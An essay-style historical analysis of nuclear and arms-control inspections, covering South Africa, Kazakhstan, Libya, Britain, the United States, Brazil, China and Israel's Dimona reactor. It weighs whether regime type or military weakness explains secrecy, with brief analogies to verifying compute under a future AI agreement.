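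F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and his government stopped production that November. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), he ordered engineers to dismantle the devices and melt down their uranium on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium left the weapons factory on 6 September, ten days before the country's inspection agreement came into force.

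The agreement required South Africa to declare its uranium but not to say what it had used the uranium for. It therefore listed hundreds of kilograms of bomb material in its opening inventory without explanation. Inspectors were suspicious, and in 1992 they asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. Their hosts showed them a metal building and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" of nuclear testing at Vastrap and "no evidence" that the uranium inventory was incomplete. Both statements were correct, but the inspectors had not learned that the site was prepared for nuclear tests.

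De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and officials finished destroying them the day before his speech. Inspectors then toured the weapons factory and its vaults, and in July they watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. South Africa let the inspectors into every site they asked to visit, including some it had not listed.

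Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine the bomb designs. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley 2020) describes two limits that both sides accepted in advance. Inspectors could not ask which foreigners had supplied the programme, because the suppliers might face prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the bombs, because the answers might expose South Africa's conventional forces. Kelley thinks neither limit did much harm. Inspectors did not need this information to find out whether the bombs were gone, so South Africa could keep it secret.

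Kelley also writes that engineers kept the weapons intact, without their uranium, until 1993 as a hedge. If so, the government could have reversed its decision to disarm more easily than outsiders realised, though it would first have had to take back the uranium, which was under IAEA inspection.

South Africa's government had several reasons to disarm. A ceasefire had ended its war in Angola, where a handful of nuclear bombs would have been of little use. Sanctions were hurting the economy. Apartheid was also about to end, and many observers suspect that de Klerk did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which won the first universal election in April 1994. The regime therefore changed after the inspections, but the expectation of that change probably helped bring them about. De Klerk's arrival mattered too, although the government had already capped the programme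 at seven bombs in 1985, four years before he took office.

### How inspectors checked that nothing was missing

Inspectors check that a declaration is correct by weighing and measuring what it lists, but to check that it is complete, they have to show that nothing has been left off. In a conversation published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that completeness became the agency's concern after its experiences in Iraq and North Korea. South Africa was an early test because it had made its bomb uranium years before any inspector arrived.

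The method starts from how an enrichment plant works. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The plant separates it into a small amount of product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less. It neither creates nor destroys any uranium-235, so the weight of the product must be

P = F(f − t)/(p − t).

Here F is the weight of natural uranium fed in, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the depleted uranium. If the result is larger than the declared stock, some bomb material may be missing.

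A small error in measuring the uranium-235 left in depleted uranium can leave enough for a bomb unaccounted for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and made a product with 90 per cent uranium-235. If the depleted uranium contained 0.30 per cent uranium-235, the plant made about 458 kilograms of product. If it contained 0.27 per cent, the plant made about 491 kilograms. The extra 33 kilograms would contain more than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

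When inspectors first calculated the balance for the South African plant, the two sides did not match. The IAEA thought this might be because the depleted uranium had been measured poorly. Managers had considered it almost worthless and had no formal programme for checking the measurements.

The inspectors then asked how much bomb uranium the plant could have made. They examined thousands of operating records showing when each part of the plant had run and, from 1980, how much electricity it had used. They also studied technical reports on unusual chemical losses that had reduced its output. By September 1993 the discrepancy had shrunk enough that old and imperfect records could explain it, and the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output matched the declaration.

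Inspectors still had to account for the uranium after it left the plant. They compared the records of the nuclear corporation that supplied it with those of the arms company that shaped it into bombs, and concluded that all of it had come back. They also matched numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks that engineers had kept for each weapon. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how engineers took apart the first bomb. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

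Inspectors were also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since inspection agreements require states to keep such records for only five years. Iraq had no comparable records of the weapons it had destroyed.

Compute accounting relies on similar arithmetic, but a training run leaves no residue like the depleted uranium that inspectors could still measure in 1992, more than ten years after the plant had produced some of it. Checking that a declaration of compute use is complete would therefore depend much more on trustworthy records made at the time.

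### Kazakhstan and the weapons it did not control

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, 104 of its largest missiles, with more than 1,400 warheads, were in Kazakhstan, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Atomic Steppe*, Togzhan Kassenova's history of the case. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led the republic's Communist Party, became the new state's president and held the office for almost three decades without facing an election he was likely to lose.

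Russian forces controlled the missiles. According to OCA Magazine's *Book Review* of the same history, Nazarbayev wanted to make sure nobody used them from Kazakh territory against his will or without his knowledge. The legal position stayed unclear until March 1994, when the two governments agreed that the weapons were Russian property temporarily located in Kazakhstan. Nazarbayev was therefore giving up a claim to weapons he could not launch, and trying to seize them would have meant confronting Moscow.

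The United States recognized Kazakhstan on 25 December 1991, according to The Diplomat's *Project Sapphire 20 Years Later and Still Relevant* (2014). The following May, Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, promising to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. It joined in February 1994, and the last warheads left for Russia in April 1995. Kelley (2023) points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that this disarmament had no systematic international verification. The IAEA later inspected the remaining nuclear material, but its inspectors never had to account for the warheads.

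In 1992 officials in Kazakhstan's new government discovered that it had inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at the Ulba metallurgical plant in a city that Soviet authorities had closed to outsiders. Two American officials saw the uranium in March 1994. It was more than 90 per cent enriched and would have appealed to any country that wanted a bomb, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington. There were rumours that Iran wanted to buy it, though Kelley notes that the rumours came from a source similar to the one behind false stories of uranium buried in Iraqi graveyards.

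That November an American team secretly flew the uranium to Tennessee in an operation called Project Sapphire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the amount at 581 kilograms and cites Kazakhstan's account that Nazarbayev started the project with Russia's full knowledge. American engineers diluted the uranium for civilian use under IAEA inspection. According to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*, Kazakhstan and the United States have since removed or diluted another 210 kilograms. Scientists also learned that Soviet experiments had left recoverable plutonium in tunnels at the Semipalatinsk test site, and Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States worked largely in secret until 2012 to seal it in.

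Nazarbayev had good reasons to cooperate. The Soviet Union had exploded more than 450 nuclear devices at Semipalatinsk, and the tests had provoked a large protest movement, which he joined. Kassenova argues, in a talk summarised by VCDNP's *Atomic Steppe*, that keeping the weapons did not fit the image Kazakhstan wanted as a new state. It also needed recognition, aid and foreign investment. Its reputation has lasted, and Kazakhstan recently offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a possible deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

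Inspection also posed little danger to Nazarbayev personally, because most of the secrets at Ulba and Semipalatinsk were Soviet. The case is weak evidence of what he would have done if inspectors had wanted to enter his security service's offices.

### Libya opened up under the same ruler

Gaddafi's Libya is the clearest case of disclosure without a change of regime. It belonged to the NPT but had been breaking its inspection agreement since the early 1980s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists unreported uranium imports, experiments that separated a small amount of plutonium, and work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Most of the centrifuge equipment came through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from him, but the parts that arrived did not include the rotating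 ones. Libya had also received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

Libyan envoys approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October, Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its banned weapons programmes, and the next day it briefed the head of the IAEA. Libya handed over bomb drawings that Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

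Kelley was one of two inspectors who looked for signs that Libya had tried to build a bomb. They visited about 20 places, including missile factories and explosives plants that a nuclear inspector would not normally see. Middle-ranking officials had to ask their superiors to approve visits, but the superiors usually answered within a day and almost always agreed. Once the leadership had decided to cooperate, the concentration of power made access easier. However, Libya refused to hand over government orders and financial records, which Kelley attributes mainly to fear that they would reveal corruption. All the declared sites were within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, and the inspectors had no outside intelligence on whether to look elsewhere.

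Accounts differ on how long Libya's openness lasted. Kelley says it ended quickly once the United States lifted sanctions and oil sales resumed. The IAEA reports that Libya kept providing prompt access beyond its legal duties and cooperated fully all eight times inspectors used their extra rights to visit sites. Kelley may be describing the weapons investigation, which depended more on goodwill, while the IAEA's report also covers routine inspection.

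Even the IAEA's account shows that Libya did not volunteer everything. The history of the programme that Libya supplied in December 2003 left out its early dealings with Khan, who had first offered it centrifuges in January 1984 and made a deal with it between 1989 and 1991. Inspectors learned of these dealings in 2007 from members of Khan's network. Libya also waited until December 2006 to show them two boxes of microfiches with designs for other nuclear plants, including one to separate plutonium. The numbers on the boxes suggested that other boxes might be missing.

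The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when the evidence supported it. It expressed remaining doubt with the phrase "not inconsistent", which it used when there was too little evidence to confirm a statement but nothing credible to contradict it. The agency used this weaker phrase for Libya's claim that it had never worked on the weapon drawings, although inspectors found no sign of such work and judged that Libya was not capable of making the parts.

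A different inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, handled chemical weapons. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, declared a stock of mustard agent and began to destroy it. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new authorities reported more mustard agent and some artillery shells that his government had not declared, and inspectors confirmed this in January 2012. The quantities were small, but Gaddafi's government had hidden them from inspectors for more than seven years while receiving praise for its openness about nuclear work.

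Fear and reward could each explain Gaddafi's decision. Kelley stresses that the invasion of Iraq made Libya fear it might be next, and describes the nuclear programme as failing. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat, has written that Libya was already willing to discuss its weapons in secret talks in 1999, which suggests that it wanted to end sanctions long before the invasion. Libya could also see that cooperation brought benefits. In March 2004 the IAEA's governing board reported Libya to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended it for correcting its violations, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya that year, a reward that Saddam Hussein had doubted he would ever receive.

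### Regime, leader and strategic situation

| | South Africa | Kazakhstan | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime before | White minority rule | Soviet one-party rule | Gaddafi's dictatorship |
| Regime after | Democracy from 1994 | Nazarbayev's personal rule until 2019 | Gaddafi's dictatorship until 2011 |
| Main threat | Sanctions and upheaval at home | A dispute with Russia; theft of nuclear material | Sanctions and possible attack |
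| Main reward | An end to isolation | Recognition, aid and investment | An end to sanctions; oil sales |
| Access | Every site requested, but no questions about suppliers or delivery systems | IAEA inspection of remaining material; no international check on warheads | Almost every site requested, but few government papers |
| Later discoveries | No hidden bomb material | Plutonium in old test tunnels | Early dealings with Khan; chemical weapons |

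South Africa changed its leader in 1989 and gave up its bombs before its regime changed in 1994, when voters removed the government that had built them. Kazakhstan became independent under the man who already ran it. Libya changed neither its leader nor its regime. The strategic situation of all three countries had changed, however. South Africa's war had ended, Kazakhstan had to find a place between Russia and the West, and Libya had watched the United States invade Iraq over banned weapons.

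The three cases cannot show how often a change in a country's strategic situation leads to inspection, because they were selected as successes. North Korea's situation also changed when it lost Soviet support. In 1992 IAEA inspectors checked whether its declaration was complete, much as they did in South Africa, and concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked for access to two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

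Romania in 1992 better supports the idea that regime type matters. After Nicolae Ceaușescu was overthrown, the new government invited the IAEA to examine plutonium work that his regime had concealed. Libya's new authorities did much the same with Gaddafi's chemical weapons. A new government can disclose its predecessor's violations without having to confess to its own. A change of regime may therefore do more to complete a declaration than to get inspectors admitted in the first place.

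The three governments also gave up less than it might seem. South Africa's army had little use for its bombs, Kazakhstan could not launch its missiles, and Libya had never enriched any uranium. A government that expects advanced AI to transform its economy and armed forces would have far more to lose. All three were much weaker than the United States, so their choices are weak evidence of how a great power would act.

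### What other governments learned from Gaddafi

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Gaddafi's forces to stop them from crushing a rebellion. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to weaken Libya before attacking it. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said the same month that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West in return for empty promises. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. When John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, it threatened to cancel a summit with Trump.

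These governments had an interest in saying so. North Korea had already tested nuclear bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's death in 2011 cannot explain why it built them. Iran accepted extensive inspections in 2015, after he died. Western governments replied that they had intervened to protect Libyan civilians and that the 2003 deal had never given Gaddafi permission to attack them. His programme also probably would not have produced a bomb by 2011.

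Still, an autocrat has particular reason to worry about Gaddafi's fate, because his own life may depend on staying in power. Saddam feared what inspectors might learn about him, but Gaddafi's example suggests that a ruler may also endanger himself by giving up something that could later have deterred an attack. Sealed chips and neutral data centres would not remove this danger, since it comes from the limit itself. The danger should matter less to China and the United States, which would keep their nuclear weapons under an AI agreement, than to a smaller autocracy that hoped AI would protect it.

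## Regime type or military weakness

Saddam's Iraq and Stalin's Soviet Union were both dictatorships, and both were weaker than the United States, so either fact could explain their secrecy. Rulers who answer to nobody may have more to hide, or any government may hide things from a stronger enemy.

Both explanations predict that strong democracies will let inspectors in and weak autocracies will keep them out. Their predictions differ for weak democracies and strong autocracies. If regime type causes secrecy, the weak democracies should admit inspectors and the strong autocracies should not. If military weakness causes it, the reverse should hold.

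Suppose that autocracy and military weakness each add to the harm a government expects from inspectors. Comparing a weak autocracy with a strong democracy shows only their combined effect. To find out which matters more, we can compare a weak democracy with a strong autocracy. Weakness matters more if the democracy expects more harm, and autocracy matters more if it expects less. Suitable weak democracies are scarce, because most democracies that rivals would want to inspect are either strong or have a strong ally.

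Inspectors can expose a state's military weakness by revealing that it has fewer weapons than others think. They can also do so by revealing where its weapons are, if an enemy could destroy them in a first strike.

### Britain's bare cupboard

Britain in the early 1930s is the best example of a democracy with weakness to hide. It was still a great power but had let its military stocks run down. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 Admiralty memorandum warning that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. At a committee meeting in June 1933, the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

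Britain was worried about what inspections would reveal to an ally as well as to its enemies. In the 1925 Locarno treaty, it had promised to help France against a German attack. If inspectors revealed how little Britain could send, the French would have no reason to rely on the promise.

Britain accepted arms limits in principle. It signed naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 that capped large warships without providing for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the Admiralty expected to learn of any violation from spies or other sources.

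Inspection came up again in November 1934, when the United States proposed a treaty on the manufacture and sale of arms at the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, international committees would visit arsenals and private factories to count the weapons in production and in stock. They could not collect designs or manufacturing secrets.

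On 14 February 1935 Lord Stanhope, the British delegate, rejected on-the-spot inspection. *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* reports that this came as "a severe shock to the meeting". A Foreign Office official told Wilson that he and Anthony Eden, a minister who often represented Britain at Geneva, had argued for inspection, but the Cabinet had overruled them. Wilson thought the Cabinet knew exactly how the French would react. The French delegate complained that Britain was asking France for a "blank check" on German rearmament while refusing to help test whether inspection could work.

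Ministers gave Parliament different reasons, according to Hansard (1935), the official record of debates. Eden told the Commons that the treaty would not limit anyone's arms, so officials in Geneva could simply check each government's figures and question it about them. Stanhope told the Lords that a country caught giving a false figure would just apologise and correct it. He doubted that the US Senate would let a committee with Japanese members into American factories. He also wanted to save inspection as a concession for later talks on arms limits.

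Some of this was reasonable, but the critics had good replies. Sir Herbert Samuel asked how anyone would find out if a country was secretly making three times as many arms as it declared. Lord Cecil did not see why states that disliked arms limits would accept them in exchange for inspection.

In January 1934 Britain offered to accept permanent supervision under a general disarmament treaty if governments agreed on everything else. Germany had already walked out of the conference, so Britain probably would not have to honour the offer. The private worries about empty stocks date from 1932 and 1933, so they cannot prove what the Cabinet was thinking in February 1935, but they explain its refusal better than its public arguments do.

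Every delegation at Geneva was considering the same American proposal, so comparing their positions is fairer than most such comparisons. A British MP listed France, Spain, Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union and China as supporting the United States on inspection. Italy sided with Britain. Japan objected too, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. Eden counted Poland as close to Britain, but an American telegram listed it among the draft's supporters.

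Leaving out Poland, four of these five democracies supported inspection, while only two of the four autocracies did. This slightly favours the regime explanation, but nine countries is a very small sample, and a country could support inspection without giving up much. The Soviet delegate, for example, said that a treaty on the arms trade had little value unless it was part of general disarmament.

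The US government was also more divided than it appeared. The War Department wanted inspectors to stay in capital cities and examine only witnesses and documents, much as Britain proposed, and the Navy shared its misgivings. American diplomats defended factory visits anyway. The two democracies took opposite sides partly because different people won the argument inside each government.

### The American right to refuse

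At the end of the 1990s the United States was both a democracy and the strongest military power, so both explanations predict that it would accept inspection. It mostly did under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Foreign inspectors monitored the destruction of its chemical weapons and visited its chemical plants. Challenge inspections, which a member can demand anywhere in another member's territory, were more controversial. The host has no right to refuse one, though it can cover equipment and restrict access to sensitive areas.

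Congress nevertheless gave the President the right, in the 1998 law that implements the treaty, to deny a request to inspect "any facility" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. This wording covers routine as well as challenge inspections. A separate provision of the U.S. Code allows him to reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision.

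The law protects private owners too. If nobody consents to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. A judge would want evidence of a violation, but states request challenge inspections when they suspect one they cannot yet prove. A rival government would also be reluctant to explain its intelligence sources to an American court.

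The warrant rule reflects the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches. The treaty's drafters foresaw such limits and let a host state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, provided it did not use them to hide a violation. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the President's power to block one remained untested.

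The United States went further with biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them and face investigation if another member accused them of cheating. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch violators, because the equipment in a weapons laboratory can look ordinary. He also said it would endanger American defence research and companies' confidential information.

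Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed some of that research. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had used commercially available equipment to build a small germ factory in Nevada. American officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, though some arms control experts disagreed about the bomb. These projects would have been awkward to show inspectors, but they had little to do with military weakness.

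The European Union's members, all democracies, had supported the protocol. Several autocracies also had objections and may have been glad to let Washington take the blame. The United States had a large biotechnology industry and secret defence research to protect, and could reject the protocol without much fear of punishment. These reasons explain its decision better than regime type or military weakness, neither of which fits the case well.

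American law shows why a democracy can be harder to inspect than a dictatorship. A free press leaves less for an inspector to reveal, but courts and property rights limit which sites the government can open to inspection. In Libya, middle-ranking officials could usually get permission for a visit within a day, and in the Soviet Union the state owned nearly every factory. An American president may have to negotiate access with a company, which can go to court or complain to Congress. The same would apply to private AI data centres.

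### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil restricted inspectors for largely commercial reasons. Its military rulers had started a secret nuclear programme in the late 1970s, outside international inspection. Civilian rule returned in 1985, and the 1988 constitution limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' nuclear sites. This sequence favours the regime explanation, although their relations had begun to improve while generals still ruled both countries.

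In 2004 the IAEA wanted to inspect a new uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges. It said its navy had developed a better design and that inspectors might leak it to competitors. Some outsiders suspected Brazil was hiding copied foreign technology.

After months of argument, Brazil let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves connecting its centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. The compromise was workable because inspectors can weigh and measure the uranium going in and out of a plant without seeing a rotor, and the piping helps them check whether someone has rearranged the centrifuges to make bomb material or divert uranium. The panels hiding the centrifuges still made the job harder, because inspectors had to make sure that nothing behind the panels bypassed the measurements.

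Brazil faced no serious threat of attack, so fear of a stronger enemy is a poor explanation for the panels. Brazilians resent demands for more openness from countries that keep nuclear weapons themselves, a complaint an autocracy can share. In a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, Brazilian diplomats opposed stricter inspection because it would worsen the "already profound imbalance between disarmament and non-proliferation obligations".

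### China's small arsenal and its growth

Chinese officials and scholars have long defended secrecy as necessary for the weaker side. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent works only if enough missiles survive an enemy's attack. For decades it had a couple of hundred warheads, while the United States had thousands. Secrecy about how many missiles China had and where they were meant that an enemy could not count on destroying them all. Chinese diplomats therefore ask the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm and disclose more first.

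The argument is strongest for missile locations. If an attacker must destroy every missile, a single one it cannot find may deter it. Publishing the total number of missiles is less dangerous, although an enemy that knew the total could tell when it had found them all.

China has applied this reasoning selectively. When states negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, it tried to make on-site inspections hard to trigger and to limit the use of other countries' intelligence as evidence. The final treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. China has been more open elsewhere. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires it to admit inspectors to its chemical plants. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement on stronger nuclear safeguards. China's version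 mainly covers its nuclear dealings with other countries, so it exposes few military secrets.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly, from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, according to US Defense Department estimates. If military weakness alone explained China's secrecy, that secrecy should be easing as the arsenal grows. China has made small moves toward openness. Its officials discussed nuclear arms control with American officials in November 2023, and in September 2024 it warned the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific. But it suspended the talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and by 2025 it still did not publish how many warheads it had.

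This does not yet refute the weakness explanation. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000 warheads in their military stockpiles, so China remains far behind. After reaching rough nuclear parity, the Soviet Union also took more than a decade to accept inspectors at its missile bases. China would provide a better test if it had a force that could clearly survive an attack and still refused to give basic figures.

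Britain and France are useful comparisons because their arsenals have usually been about as small as China's used to be. France said in 2015 that it had fewer than 300 warheads, and Britain has published ceilings for its stockpile. This openness favours the regime explanation, but both countries keep missiles on submarines at sea, so publishing a total does not help an enemy find them. Both are also US allies. Britain became more secretive in 2021, when it raised its ceiling and stopped publishing the number of warheads available for use. Israel and India, democracies with small arsenals and hostile neighbours, publish no totals.

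### What the cases show together

The table compares the predictions with the main cases. "Secure" means a state had little reason to fear attack, or had enough weapons to deter one.

| | Weak or exposed | Strong or secure |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Regime type predicts openness; weakness predicts refusal. Germany obstructed Allied inspectors in the 1920s. Britain refused factory inspections in 1935. | Both predict openness. The United States proposed factory inspections in 1934 but reserved a right to refuse in 1998 and rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. Brazil covered its centrifuges in 2004. |
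| Autocracy | Both predict refusal. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s and North Korea refused them in 1993. Libya opened up in 2003. | Regime type predicts refusal; weakness predicts openness. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1986 and 1987. China still keeps its growing arsenal secret. |

Where the two explanations predict different behavior, military weakness fits the cases somewhat better than regime type. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all behaved roughly as the weakness explanation predicts, and China is the main exception so far. But Germany had disarmed under foreign orders, and the Soviet Union changed its position only after Gorbachev took over.

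The American and Brazilian cases count against both regime type and military weakness as explanations, since neither country was autocratic or weak. The American retreat on inspections under the INF Treaty in 1987 fits the same pattern. These governments had military or industrial secrets to protect, and they could refuse inspections because they were willing to accept the consequences.

Some democracies, like some autocracies, are therefore exceptions to the premise that any government that wants a deal will accept the monitoring. But these exceptions do little to show that regime type matters. With verification, regime type could still make a large difference only if autocracies refuse inspections more often than democracies in a similar position, or refuse more important ones.

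### What treaty membership can and cannot prove

Governments' decisions on the IAEA's Additional Protocol are the obvious larger sample, and might show how often dictatorships refuse inspection. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places than ordinary safeguards do. Member states approved the model text in 1997 in response to secret nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea and Romania, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). All three governments were dictatorships, but that is weak evidence of which governments accept the stronger rules.

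No statistical study has settled whether regime type or military weakness better predicts acceptance, so neither has a reliable effect size. Membership lists are hard to interpret. Of the countries surveyed in Hiroshima for Peace's *Cooperation with the IAEA*, 23 call the protocol an integral part of nuclear safeguards. Most of them are democracies, but they include the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. Brazil and Argentina, both democracies, had not signed one by 2024.

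The dates in the IAEA's *AP status list* illustrate the problem. Uzbekistan, then a harsh dictatorship, brought its protocol into force three months after signing it in 1998. The United States signed the same year but took more than a decade to bring its protocol into force. Vanuatu, a small Pacific democracy, did so on the day it signed in 2013. Vanuatu had no nuclear industry to inspect, while the United States had a vast one and kept the right to exclude activities connected with national security. A study that recorded only whether each country had accepted the protocol would treat Vanuatu and the United States as the same result.

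Other influences overlap with regime type. The European Union's members coordinated their decisions, and many democracies had American protection. The United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol while seeking American nuclear technology. A convincing study would compare countries with substantial nuclear programmes, account for alliances and outside threats, and separately measure press freedom, limits on executive power, the ruler's security and how much access inspectors got. That would leave few countries to compare, and even fewer weak democracies or strong autocracies.

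### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Even perfect data would leave a deeper problem, because secrecy changes how much an inspection can reveal. Inspectors learn less where much is already public, as in Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two hypothetical states. For example, Britain publicly admitted serious deficiencies in its defences in March 1935, weeks after rejecting factory inspections, though inspectors could still have learned the details.

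The harm from an inspection is then closer to the product of what a state's military secrets are worth to an enemy and the share still secret than to a sum of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak state's secrets are worth 10 and a strong state's are worth 4, and that 70 per cent of this value has already leaked out in a democracy but only 10 per cent in an autocracy. Inspectors could then reveal secrets worth 9 in the weak autocracy, 3.6 in the strong autocracy, 3 in the weak democracy and 1.2 in the strong democracy. Comparing the weak democracy with the strong autocracy, which was supposed to separate the effects of regime type and military weakness, would show almost no difference, although both matter a great deal.

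In this example, neither regime type nor military weakness accounts for a fixed share of the harm. Making the weak autocracy as open as the democracy would reduce the harm by 6, and making it strong would reduce it by 5.4. These reductions add up to 11.4, more than the original harm of 9, because some of the same harm would be removed by either change.

Regime type and military weakness can also cause each other. A government that fears attack may censor its newspapers and give more power to its security services, which makes the country less democratic. A dictator may provoke sanctions or foreign plots against him that weaken the country. Saddam did both, so anyone who treats his regime and Iraq's weakness as independent will misjudge both.

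## Democracies that misled their partners: Israel and India

A government can let inspectors in and still fool them. The substitution claim rests on the assumption that this is no easier in a dictatorship than in a democracy. Israel and India both held competitive elections throughout the 1960s, and both used reactors from friendly democracies to make plutonium for nuclear explosives while describing the work as peaceful. These cases are awkward for the common view that deception is much easier for a dictator, who need not fear exposure by a newspaper or an opposition politician.

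Israel lied to American scientists who came to inspect. Both Israel and India made ambiguous promises, then relied on the meaning that suited them. India also never accepted effective inspection of the reactor that made its plutonium, though this refusal was not deception, since the other side knew from the start that it could not check. Better access might have exposed Israel's lie, and more precise wording might have ruled out India's interpretation of its promise.

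### What American visitors saw at Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, but the plutonium can't be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the spent fuel. Israel bought a six-storey underground reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain in a separate deal. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the company kept working on the plant after President Charles de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960.

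The US government first heard of Dimona in the summer of 1960 from an American corporate official, according to the National Security Archive (2015). On 2 December an American intelligence committee reported that the project included a plutonium separation plant. On 21 December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor. According to Burr and Cohen's *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024), no other known American intelligence report correctly reported the plant. Until the late 1960s, later estimates said Israel had not yet decided whether to build one, and historians cannot explain why the first finding disappeared.

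*Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (1961) describes the first American visit to Dimona, which the two men made for the US Atomic Energy Commission on 20 May 1961. It was a holiday, so they met only guards, the director and a few senior staff. A public relations official from the defence ministry went everywhere with them in Israel, and their hotel rooms were in his name. Their hosts answered questions freely but gave them no papers and allowed no photographs. The hosts said Dimona would give Israel experience it needed for nuclear power.

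The hosts also mentioned plans for a small pilot plant to separate plutonium. It would have handled a kilogram of spent fuel a day, so it would have needed more than 16 years to process the about six tons of fuel in the reactor's design. Israel later reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months in the underground plant. Historians do not know whether Israel talked about the pilot plant to distract attention from the underground one.

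A second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes. President John Kennedy then demanded two full inspections a year. Operators using a reactor for research would change its fuel about every two years, but operators who wanted the most weapons-grade plutonium would change it about every six months, so annual visits could miss a change. In letters published by the National Security Archive (2019), Kennedy warned that American support for Israel would be at risk if he could not get reliable information. Levi Eshkol, who had just succeeded Ben-Gurion, took almost seven weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but never agreed to two a year.

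Eshkol also promised that the Americans could visit before the reactor started up. When they came on 18 January 1964, their hosts said it had been running since 26 December. The Israeli Atomic Energy Commission's website now gives the start date as July 1963. If that is correct, the reactor was already running when Eshkol made his promise in August. The visitors spent about 11 hours at the site, saw the empty space set aside for the pilot plant, and believed they had inspected every significant facility.

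The State Department sought better terms for the next visit: at least two days, full access to the reactor and its operating records, independent measurements and a check on where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol rejected them and said the Americans must come as guests, not inspectors. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) notes that Washington did not push back. Eshkol had chosen the date, 30 January 1965, nearly eight weeks in advance. The visit lasted ten hours, and the hosts ended it before the team had been inside every building. The team still concluded that Israel had no near-term possibility of developing weapons at the site.

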